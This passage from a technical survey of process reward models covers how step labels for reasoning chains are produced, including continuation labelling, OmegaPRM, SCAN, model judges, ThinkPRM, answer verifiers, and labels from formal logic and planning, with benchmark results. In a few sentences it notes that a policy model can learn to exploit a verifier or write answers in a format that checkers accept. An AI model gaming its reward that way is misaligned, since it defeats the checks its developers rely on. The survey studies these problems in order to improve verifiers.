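| 1. Ann needs 30 ÷ 6 = 5 packs. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2. Each pack costs £9. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3. Five packs cost 5 × 9 = £40. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4. The change is 50 − 40 = £10. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The error is in step 3, where the soft label drops sharply. Step 3 still gets a positive hard label because one continuation happened to redo the multiplication, so the first negative hard label is at step 4.

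Sampling more continuations makes it more likely that one will reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. *Math-Shepherd* compared human labels for 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, whereas soft labels moved closer to the human ones as continuations were added. But PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels with eight continuations, mainly because hard labels fit a standard language-model training setup.

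When the resulting PRM chose among 256 solutions by a LLaMA2-70B model to each of the 500 held-out MATH problems, it picked a correct solution 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. The researchers attribute this to their dataset being four times larger, and to the human labels in PRM800K being for GPT-4's solutions, while the test used solutions from weaker open models.

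### Finding the first error with fewer continuations

Labelling every step of a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce this number with a binary search for the first error. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, cuts a wrong solution in the middle and samples continuations from the cut. If at least one reaches the correct answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the error is probably in the first half.

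In their illustration, a quarter of the continuations from step 4 succeed, so the search moves to a later step. Half of those from step 6 succeed, so it moves later again. None from step 7 succeed, so step 7 is the first error. With eight continuations per check, this search takes 24 continuations, while checking every step of an eight-step solution would take 64. In general, a solution with $M$ steps and $k$ continuations per check needs on the order of $k \log M$ continuations instead of $kM$.

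The search is based on the assumption that no continuation succeeds once a solution has gone wrong. In the notebook example, a check after step 3 would find the one lucky continuation, so the search would move on to later steps and miss the real error.

OmegaPRM also reuses the continuations. It stores them in a tree and later searches some of them for errors of their own, so a single question yields many labelled steps. To decide which continuation $r$ from starting point $s$ to search next, it uses the value

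$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{1-\mathrm{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the soft label of the starting point and $\mathrm{len}(r)$ is the continuation's length in tokens. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A 500-token continuation has a value of 0.76 if 75% of the continuations from its starting point succeed, and 0.54 if only 25% do. The rule therefore favours short failures from promising positions, much like the convincing wrong answers in PRM800K. A further term favours starting points that the search has rarely visited.

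With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 produced by labelling every step. The researchers trained on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels. They had already dropped questions for which 32 sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because continuations for those questions give little information about any particular step.

Accuracy improved much less than efficiency. Luo and colleagues report that a fine-tuned Gemini Pro model's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. Majority voting over 64 solutions reached 67.2% without the PRM, so the PRM-weighted vote added only 2.2 percentage points. A PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points in the same test.

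### Why the labels depend on the completer

A continuation label records what the completer does after a step, so it depends on the completer as well as on whether the step is correct. A strong completer that always rechecks its arithmetic could recover from the incorrect step "5 × 9 = £40" and give it a high label, while a weak one might fail after a correct first step and give it a low label.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used seven completers from the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to label steps from PRM800K. Their hard labels matched the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. The largest model reached 63.1%, so size alone did not improve agreement. *Math-Shepherd*'s figure of 86% came from a small sample of easier problems.

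*SCAN* uses several completers to estimate where the first error falls in solutions from ProcessBench, and compares the estimates with the positions marked by people. An estimate that is too early usually means that the completer failed on its own after a correct step. These cases are concentrated in questions that the completer seldom answers correctly from scratch. If the estimate is too late, the completer repaired a mistake, as in the notebook example. These estimates are often only a step or two late.

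The share of correct answers that a completer gives when it starts from the question alone is called its self-confidence, $SC(q)$. *SCAN* uses this number to choose training data and to correct labels. On questions with high self-confidence, it accepts solutions with the right final answer as fully correct and spends continuations only on solutions with a wrong one. It then divides the soft label $c_t$ by the self-confidence:

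$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\, 1\right)$$

This correction applies only to the first step with no successful continuation and the two steps before it. Earlier steps keep their hard labels. If the completer solves the notebook question from scratch 75% of the time, the labels become 1, 1, 0.17 and 0. Step 2 rises from 0.75 to 1 because the completer does no worse after it than from scratch, and step 3 now has a low label even though one continuation succeeded.

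On ProcessBench, the procedure reduced the share of noisy data from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama 3.1 8B as the completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *SCAN* then trained a PRM on 101,000 examples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The PRM reached an F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 of a PRM trained on PRM800K. F1 here combines accuracy at locating the first error with accuracy at recognising error-free solutions. Adding data from two other completers raised the score to 59.1. The paper's headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, is less informative because 19.9 is the score of the untrained base model acting as a judge.

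The improvement was uneven across types of error. In a hand-checked sample of 60 errors, *SCAN*'s PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. This is a bad sign for open-domain tasks, where calculation errors are rarer. The sample is small, though, and the PRM was trained only on mathematics.

Noise-aware learning deals with repaired mistakes more directly. It uses a model to judge whether a successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labeled and, if so, counts that continuation as a failure for the step. In the notebook example, the one success after step 3 would no longer count, and the hard label would correctly fall to 0. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both completer and judge, agreement with the human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2%.

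This filter cannot help a correct step whose continuations all fail. For those steps the researchers train a PRM, compare its score $r_t$ with the current label $\tilde{y}_t$, and replace the label when the two differ by more than a threshold $\delta$:

$$\tilde{y}_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - \tilde{y}_t| > \delta \\ \tilde{y}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The PRM is then retrained on the new labels, and the process is repeated with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rule assumes that when the PRM and a label strongly disagree, the label is more often wrong. This is plausible after the first filter has removed many bad labels, but if the PRM has learned an error from bad labels, relabeling could reinforce it.

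The researchers tested each stage on ProcessBench and on choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to problems from four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Repaired mistakes removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Repaired mistakes removed, then relabelled | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Majority voting, which needs no reward model, scored 75.8% on the same solutions. The corrections made the PRM much better at finding errors, but only brought it level with majority voting at selecting answers.

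### Model judges and consensus filtering

A model judge can label steps without continuations. The prompt usually contains the question, the numbered steps, and an instruction to write a short critique of each step followed by a verdict in a fixed format. A program then extracts the verdicts. The judge doesn't need a reference answer, so the method is attractive for law and other subjects where continuation labelling is hard to apply. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies the method to questions that need retrieved documents. The researchers labelled 50 search trajectories themselves, and their labels agreed with the judge's 84% of the time.

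Judges can be unreliable in mundane ways. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked open reasoning models to check solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Changing a few words of the prompt could change the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Some outputs had no usable verdict because the model solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution, repeated itself endlessly, or reached its output limit before it finished reasoning.

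Consensus filtering removes many bad outputs by keeping a written assessment only if its verdict matches a label already known from another source. Khalifa and colleagues took solutions from PRM800K and had the model QwQ-32B-Preview write several assessments of each. They kept an assessment if it followed the format, stayed under 4,096 tokens and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 assessments, which cover about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K.

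Khalifa and colleagues also tried a weaker filter, which compared only the verdict on the last step with the correctness of the final answer. It let through 128,000 assessments, compared with 65,000 for the step-by-step filter, but training on them produced a substantially worse PRM. Even the step-by-step filter compares only verdicts, so an assessment that reaches the right verdicts for bad reasons can still pass.

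The known label can also come from continuations, as in Zhang and colleagues' filter, which keeps a solution in the training data only if the judge and the continuation labels agree about it. Correcting the continuation labels before filtering still helped in *SCAN*'s test with 100,000 examples and QwQ-32B as the judge, raising the ProcessBench F1 from 52.5 to 60.8.

### Training a PRM to output numbers

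Most PRMs are discriminative, meaning that they output a number for each step directly. The standard training objective is cross-entropy. If $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $r_t$ is the PRM's score, the loss for a chain of $T$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \right]$$

For a step with label 1, the loss is 0.11 if the model's score is 0.9 and 2.30 if the score is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. With a soft label of 0.125, the loss is smallest when the score is also 0.125. Lightman and colleagues have the model predict the label as a single token after each step, which lets it score a whole solution in one pass. They train only on steps up to the first error.

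Pairwise ranking compares two possible next steps after the same beginning. Suppose that a share $p$ of the continuations from step X succeed, and a share $q$ of those from step Y. Luo and colleagues imagine drawing one continuation from each. X wins if only its continuation succeeds, which has probability $p(1-q)$, and a tie counts as half a win:

$$P(\text{X preferred}) = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-p)(1-q) + pq\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q)$$

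If $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.125$, X is preferred with probability 0.81. Training pushes the PRM's preference for X over the other step towards this probability. The loss depends on which step is better and by how much, so the absolute scores matter less.

Luo and colleagues compared the objectives on a small set of steps from MATH test problems. The model trained with cross-entropy on soft labels classified 70.1% of the steps correctly, compared with 64.2% for pairwise ranking and 63.3% for cross-entropy on hard labels. But *Math-Shepherd* found no real difference between soft and hard labels, and *SCAN* got its best results from a mixture that used soft labels only near the estimated error. The best choice may depend on how well the completer's ability matches the difficulty of the questions.

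### Training a PRM to write assessments

A generative PRM writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. It learns by next-token prediction, the same objective that trains ordinary language models. Given a question $q$, a solution $S$ and an assessment with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(z_j \mid q, S, z_1, \dots, z_{j-1})$$

The step labels affect training through the verdicts in the text and the filter used to select which assessments to keep. They do not appear in this formula.

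ThinkPRM, the model that Khalifa and colleagues trained on their 1,000 filtered assessments, works in this way. It writes a critique and a verdict for each step, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens. The researchers then append the question "Is the solution correct?" and turn the probabilities of the next word into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This score covers the whole solution, or the part written so far, so complete solutions need no aggregation rule. Averaging several assessments of the same solution can make the score steadier, but it takes more computation.

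Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a discriminative PRM built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on all 712,000 step labels in the PRM800K training set. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench. Although trained only on mathematics, it also led by 8 percentage points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on programming problems. The physics set has only 86 questions, so the lead there is about seven questions. Still, the discriminative PRM got markedly worse at 32 samples per question, the largest number used, which suggests its scores had not transferred well to physics.

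Generative PRMs can also use tools. In *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons about each step and checks it with code before giving a verdict. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions related work that trains step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. Both approaches suit steps that can be written as a calculation or a formal statement, but few steps in a legal or historical argument can.

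Writing an assessment is slow. In *SCAN*'s speed test on four graphics processors, its discriminative 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 44 solutions per second, while a reasoning model of the same size that wrote long critiques scored one every two seconds. ThinkPRM's scores also cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank solutions that all look good. After ThinkPRM labels one step incorrect, it is more likely to label the following steps incorrect too. In a list of independent facts, one false date could therefore cause it to mislabel several of the facts that follow.

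## Why labels and verifiers are scarce outside mathematics and code

The usual explanation for the shortage of step labels in law, medicine or history is that human labelling, continuation labelling and model judges all work badly there. Spelled out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. Cheap step labels need an automatic check of the final answer.
2. Free-form answers defeat the usual check, which is exact matching.
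3. Multiple-choice answers are easy to match, but they offer so few options that lucky guesses make continuation labels nearly empty.
4. Expert labels are costly, and experts disagree.
5. Model judges are unreliable when they have no answer to check.

Most of these claims are partly true. The claim about answer checks is too strong, because programs can label steps in planning and formal logic without using the final answer.

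### Labels that depend on the final answer

Continuation labelling can easily produce 64 final answers for a single chain. In mathematics, a program can compare them with a reference answer, and in code, compilers and tests can check them. In law, a lawyer would have to read all 64. Learned models can score tasks that have no such automatic check, but Yang and colleagues point out that their scores remain proxies for the real goal.

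Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) give some idea in *General-Reasoner* of how many questions can be checked automatically. They wanted training questions from every subject and started with about 5 million instructions crawled from educational sites and forums such as StackExchange. They went back to the original pages for human-written answers and had Gemini 1.5 Pro select questions with a clearly verifiable short answer, which left about 1 million. They then dropped mathematics below university level and every question that Gemini 2.0 Flash got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight. This left about 230,000 questions, less than 5% of the original number.

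This overstates the shortage, since some sites showed their answers only to members and the later filters mostly selected for difficulty and balance. But even the 1 million is only a fifth of the collection, and it includes a lot of mathematics.

### Matching free-form answers

Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the checker marked "4.9 N·m" as wrong when the reference was "4.9 J", which is the same quantity. In another, it rejected a response that gave the two right pressures in a full sentence, with one more decimal place than the reference.

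Ma and colleagues' replacement is a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to compare answers. It reads the question, the reference answer and the short answer extracted from the response, writes a chain of thought, and ends with "true" or "false". It was trained on candidate answers and verdicts that Gemini 2.0 Flash had already produced. They considered Gemini itself too expensive to use as the checker in large-scale reinforcement learning.

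Of 50,000 sampled answers that Gemini had accepted as correct, the small verifier accepted 78.7% and the rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. The rule-based checker had the most trouble with lists and free text. It had some trouble even with multiple-choice questions, because a response may spell out the option instead of giving its letter.

The test contains only answers that Gemini accepted, so it measures how often a verifier rejects correct answers but not how often it accepts wrong ones. A verifier that always returned "true" would score 100%.

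For continuation labels, the missing number is the more important one. Take the hard-label rule, where one success in eight continuations makes a step good, and suppose that half of the continuations from a good step are correct. If the verifier recognises 78.7% of correct answers, and its errors are independent, the step still passes with probability 0.98. With the rule-based checker's 22.2%, it passes with probability 0.61. Now take a bad step whose continuations are all wrong. If the verifier wrongly accepts just 5% of wrong answers, the step passes with probability

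$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

A verifier can reject a fifth of correct answers with little effect on hard labels, but accepting even a small share of wrong answers makes a third of the labels on bad steps incorrect.

Ma and colleagues used the verifier to reward final answers, not to label steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 120 updates with each checker. The model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro with the trained verifier and 58.1% with the rules. On mathematics, it scored 50.4% and 50.0%, respectively. The gains are small compared with the gap in agreement, perhaps because a policy model can learn to write answers in the format the rules accept.

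Trained verifiers therefore weaken the premise about free-form answers only when the answers are short. The verifier still needs a reference answer, and Ma and colleagues subtract up to half of the reward when an answer's length differs from the reference's, which would penalize a good but longer explanation. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) adds the practical objections that the method depends on a strong verifier, that the policy model can learn to exploit the verifier, and that the verifier takes up memory throughout training. Inflated verifier scores have also been found on medical questions. Trained verifiers don't help with essays, which have no reference answer for comparison.

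### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions avoid the matching problem, but a wrong chain can reach the right letter by luck. Suppose a bad step leaves the completer with no idea of the answer, so that it guesses evenly among $m$ options. The probability that at least one of eight continuations is correct is

$$P(\text{bad step passes}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^8$$

The table gives this probability for three kinds of question. The third column assumes that half of all steps are good and that good steps always pass. The last column uses a stricter rule that requires six of the eight continuations to succeed.

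| Options | Bad step passes (one success needed) | Share of passing steps that are good | Bad step passes (six successes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 64% | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 53% | 0.004 |
| 2 (yes/no) | 0.996 | 50% | 0.14 |

On yes/no questions, a positive hard label is almost uninformative because half of the steps that pass are good, the same share as before labelling. A negative label would be informative, but only one bad step in 256 gets one. With 16 continuations instead of eight, the share of bad steps that pass on ten-option questions rises from 0.57 to 0.81.

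The stricter rule is an easy fix if the completer is good at the subject. A good step from which 80% of continuations succeed passes it with probability 0.80. If only 30% succeed, the probability is about 0.01, so nearly all good steps get a negative label. Small models have success rates about this low on law. In Ma and colleagues' results for MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 58.9% on mathematics questions and 25.5% on law. After training on questions from many subjects, it scored 75.5% and 32.1%. Larger models do much better overall (DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.0% on the whole benchmark), so a stronger and more expensive completer removes part of the problem.

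Uniform guessing is itself an idealisation. If the completer can rule out six of ten options, it guesses among four, and a bad step's pass rate rises to 0.90. The completer may also favour one option. If all eight continuations settle on the same answer to a yes/no question, a bad step gets either eight successes or none, and no threshold can separate the bad steps with eight successes from good steps. Other errors lead reliably to a wrong answer. After "Haydn died in 1789", nearly every continuation will conclude that Haydn died before Mozart, so the step correctly gets a negative label even though the question has only two options. The premise therefore holds for bad steps that leave the completer guessing, but it is too pessimistic about those that lead it to a particular wrong answer.

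### What expert labels cost

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of how well models judge AI safety research proposals, is an unusually well-documented case of expert labelling. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

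Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on every five prompts, with three proposals per prompt. All 45 prompts took about 90 hours of researcher time. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred one, so each usable label took roughly an hour of expert work. These labels compare whole proposals, and labelling the individual steps of an argument would presumably take longer.

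Before discussion, two researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time, using a score for each proposal drawn at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals.

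Some of the disagreement had mundane causes, such as a misread proposal, that discussion can fix. But researchers also disagreed about how well a technique would work, which they can't settle without running the experiment.

Annotators also disagree about mathematics. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that *ProcessBench* discarded 30% of its annotated mathematics solutions because annotators did not agree well enough. REVEAL's annotators had similar trouble with general-knowledge questions, where their agreement scores were just under 0.5. In mathematics, however, someone can work through the disputed step and find out who was right.

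None of these annotators were labelling as doctors or lawyers. Agreement might be higher for medical steps covered by a clear guideline than for research proposals, and it could be lower for the choice between a by-law's wording and its purpose. The evidence supports the claim that expert labels are slow and noisy, but gives no figures for either profession.

### Judges with no answer to check

*TASTE* also tests model judges on a task with no reference answers. The best model Baig and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. The other models scored as low as about 41%. With 92 pairs, any score within about ten points of 50% could be the result of guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

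Two faults partly explain the models' poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing that question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time, much closer to the researchers' accuracy.

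Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and hurt others. The written justifications from models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

A reader commenting on *TASTE* objects that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote few tokens and could not search the web, so neither gave a considered opinion. That seems fair. The labels are also opinions about proposals that nobody has carried out, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. Judging a research plan is also quite different from judging one step of an argument.

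Results are very different when a model can measure what happens. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran before reporting the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The two benchmarks test different skills on different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the problem is the lack of a way to check results rather than a general weakness in judging research.

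A written rubric can replace part of that check. RAND, a US research organisation, found that its best automatic grader, when given a rubric, graded open-ended answers as well as a small pilot group of non-expert humans, with several orders of magnitude less time and money. Judges are much worse at labelling steps without the reference answer. The premise about judges is fairly well supported for tasks with neither a rubric nor an answer, and less well supported where people can write down in advance what a good response must contain.

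### Exact labels from formal logic

The main objection to the whole argument is that a program can sometimes check the step itself. Kamoi and colleagues do this with Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. Suppose the premises are $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $A$, and the task is to prove $C$. A model writes two steps:

- Step 1: from $A \to B$ and $A$, conclude $B$.
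- Step 2: from $B$ and $A \to B$, conclude $C$.

To test a step, the program takes its premises, adds the negation of its conclusion, and looks for a contradiction. For step 1 the formulas are

$$(\neg A \lor B) \land A \land \neg B$$

These cannot all be true, so the step is valid. For step 2 they are

$$B \land (\neg A \lor B) \land \neg C$$

These can all be true when $B$ is true and $C$ is false, so the step is invalid. It cites $A \to B$ where it needed $B \to C$. The final answer is still right, and a continuation label would probably have marked the step correct.

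The resulting dataset, FoVer-40K, has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. Half of the steps come from logic problems, which Z3 checked. The rest come from formal proofs that an answer to a grade-school word problem is correct, which Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs, checked. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the solutions, and no person or model had to label anything.

Kamoi and colleagues trained PRMs on these labels and tested them on ordinary prose. Each PRM chose among seven responses per question by comparing their minimum step scores. The table compares each PRM with its base model, used as a PRM before this training.

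| Accuracy of the chosen response (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic in prose (2 test sets) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics (4) | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Whether one text implies another (2) | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Puzzles on schedules, shuffled objects and word sorting (3) | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics (1) | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

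The labels transfer from formulas to prose. The biggest gains are for Llama, on puzzles and on comparisons of two texts, where the question contains everything needed for the answer. Only the last row tests much outside knowledge, and there one model got slightly worse and the other slightly better, each by five or six questions out of 250. A PRM built from Qwen and trained on PRM800K's human labels for mathematics did better on that row, with 62.0%. With a stronger base model, Qwen 3 4B, the average gain over five test sets was only 0.7 points.

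Formal labels can also make a PRM too strict. When a solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44, the trained PRM scored the step 0.68, while the untrained model scored it 1.00. A proof checker can't accept a value as "close enough", but doctors estimating doses and historians giving approximate dates do so constantly.

Researchers do not understand well why training on formulas should help with prose. *VeriBound* (2026) starts from this question and offers a theoretical framework for it. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that changing the form of the input disturbs a PRM less than it disturbs a model that has to write the solutions, because a PRM always outputs either "correct" or "incorrect".

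### Exact labels from planning

In planning problems, a program can determine more about a step than whether it is valid. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) uses problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard formal language for planning problems. Each problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with exact rules about when each is possible and what it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and each action serves as one reasoning step.

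Their procedure samples several random actions in the current state, including impossible ones, and has a planning program grade each of them. Templates turn the actions into sentences. The procedure then takes the best action, moves to the next state, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Because the planner is guaranteed to find a shortest plan, it can sort every action into one of five grades (the examples here are illustrations):

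| Grade | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Load a car at a dock where the ferry is not moored | 0 |
| Dead end: the goal becomes unreachable | Push a box into a corner away from its target | 0.25 |
| Needs backtracking | Sail off empty and have to return for the waiting car | 0.5 |
| Valid but not optimal | Take the car to its destination by way of a third dock | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Load the waiting car | 1 |

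These rewards are exact, but they measure progress as well as correctness, so a detour with the ferry loses a quarter of a point even though it contains no mistake.

The PDDL2PRM dataset has 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, including block stacking, parcel delivery, lifts and the Tower of Hanoi. Generating it required no language model or graphics processors. Pisano and Navigli left out problems with very long plans, mainly because PRMs learn poorly from them.

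They trained PRMs on PRM800K or *Math-Shepherd* data, with and without an equal amount of planning data, and tested them on MR-Ben, where the task is to find the first wrong step in solutions from several subjects. MR-Ben uses the same F1 score as ProcessBench.

| Base model and training data | Mathematics | Medicine | Biology | Logic | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PRM800K | 39.3 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
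| Llama, PRM800K and planning | 44.4 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 28.1 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, PRM800K | 47.5 | 23.9 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, PRM800K and planning | 53.6 | 30.0 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Qwen, *Math-Shepherd* | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen, *Math-Shepherd* and planning | 43.2 | 9.0 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen, planning only | 26.3 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 12.8 |

Planning data helped in every subject shown, and it helped more outside mathematics than one might expect from sentences about ferries and boxes. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since the combined training sets were twice as large as the ones they were compared with. A PRM trained on planning data alone did badly on prose, although it scored 87.7 on planning problems. Pisano and Navigli attribute the poor results on prose partly to the stiff language of the templates.

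The F1 scores also obscure a trade-off. On medical solutions, the planning data raised the share of first errors the Llama PRM located from 14.0% to only 24.9%, while the share of error-free solutions it recognised fell from 84.4% to 61.9%. The PRM flagged errors more readily in general, much as Kamoi and colleagues' PRM did with rounding.

Pisano and Navigli examined 100 cases by hand and found that the PRMs trained with planning data were better at catching set-up errors, such as invalid assumptions or unjustified constraints. They suspect that training in checking whether an action's preconditions hold carries over to prose. That would be useful in law, where many arguments fail because a rule's conditions are not met.

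Cheap step labels require an automatic check, though not necessarily of the final answer. Logic and planning problems allow one because they state every relevant fact and their rules fix which moves are allowed. Legal and medical reasoning chains keep bringing in outside facts, and in REVEAL most of the faults were in such facts. The Z3 solver can show that a conclusion follows from "this drug is safe in pregnancy", but it cannot check whether that premise is true.

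## Training on many subjects with labels written by a language model

A large language model can often recognise a false statement about medicine or law without a formal checker. Zeng and colleagues relied on this ability to build VersaPRM, a PRM for 14 subjects. A language model judge wrote all of its multi-subject step labels.

### How far mathematics PRMs carry over

Zeng and colleagues first tested whether existing PRMs were good enough. They drew 150 questions from each subject in MMLU-Pro, dropped 41 duplicates, and had Llama 3.1 8B write 128 chains per question. They then weighted each chain's vote by its minimum step score from PRMs trained on mathematics. The table gives accuracy with 16 chains per question. The last three columns show the change from majority voting in percentage points.

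| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Llama 3.1 8B trained on PRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Health | 63.36% | +0.14 | +1.14 | +2.14 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
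| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.15% | +1.02 | +1.01 | +4.07 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM helped in mathematics and somewhat in chemistry and physics, where many steps are calculations. Its gains of 0.35 points in law and 0.20 in history each amount to less than one question. The published mathematics PRMs, used with best-of-N, did worse than majority voting outside mathematics.

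A newer PRM for mathematics may transfer better to other subjects. In *GPRM* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.67 at recognising correct answers to MMLU-Pro questions, not far below its 0.71 on competition mathematics. It scored 0.58 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. But a single MMLU-Pro score can't show whether the model is any better at law.

### Labels from a judge that knows the answer

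For training, Zeng and colleagues took up to 500 other MMLU-Pro questions per subject, 5,750 in all. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 chains for each question. The team removed chains that were too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098.

The judge was the larger Llama 3.1 70B. It took the question, the reference answer and the numbered steps as input, generated reasoning about them, and output the position of the first bad step, or −1 if there was none. Following the first-error convention, the pipeline discards every step after the first bad one. This gave 487,380 labelled steps, of which 47,163 are labelled wrong (one for each chain with an error). Continuation labelling, at eight continuations per step, would have required almost four million.

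The judge's instructions define a bad step broadly, as one that is incorrect, hard to verify, off topic or unproductive. A reasonable approach can count as good even if it goes in the wrong direction. Two parts of this definition could cause problems in law. A correct reference to an obscure case might count as bad because it is hard to verify. A step also counts as bad if it contradicts the reference answer, so in a case like that of the electric scooter, that answer would determine which line of argument counts as bad.

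Zeng and colleagues checked the labels by hand for 30 questions, with one chain marked correct and two marked wrong for each. They agreed with the judge on 25 of the 30 chains marked correct (83%, 95% confidence interval about 66% to 93%) and 42 of the 60 marked wrong (70%, interval about 57% to 80%). From this they estimate that about 75% of all the chains have correct labels, compared with roughly 80% for PRM800K. The sample is small, with only about two questions per subject.

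They then removed both the definitions and the reference answer from the prompt. Agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the first group of chains and from 70% to 62% on the second. Without this information, the judge must have flagged errors in nearly all the chains that the researchers considered sound. Agreement fell much less in the second group because a judge that flags almost every chain will usually be right about one that does contain an error.

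The test cannot separate the effect of removing the reference answers from that of removing the definitions. This matters for open-domain tasks such as essays and legal memos, because people can write definitions for them but they have no reference answers. Pham and colleagues' judge also did worse without a list of error types, so the missing definitions could explain part of the fall, though I would guess that the missing answers explain more of it.

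### What the new labels added

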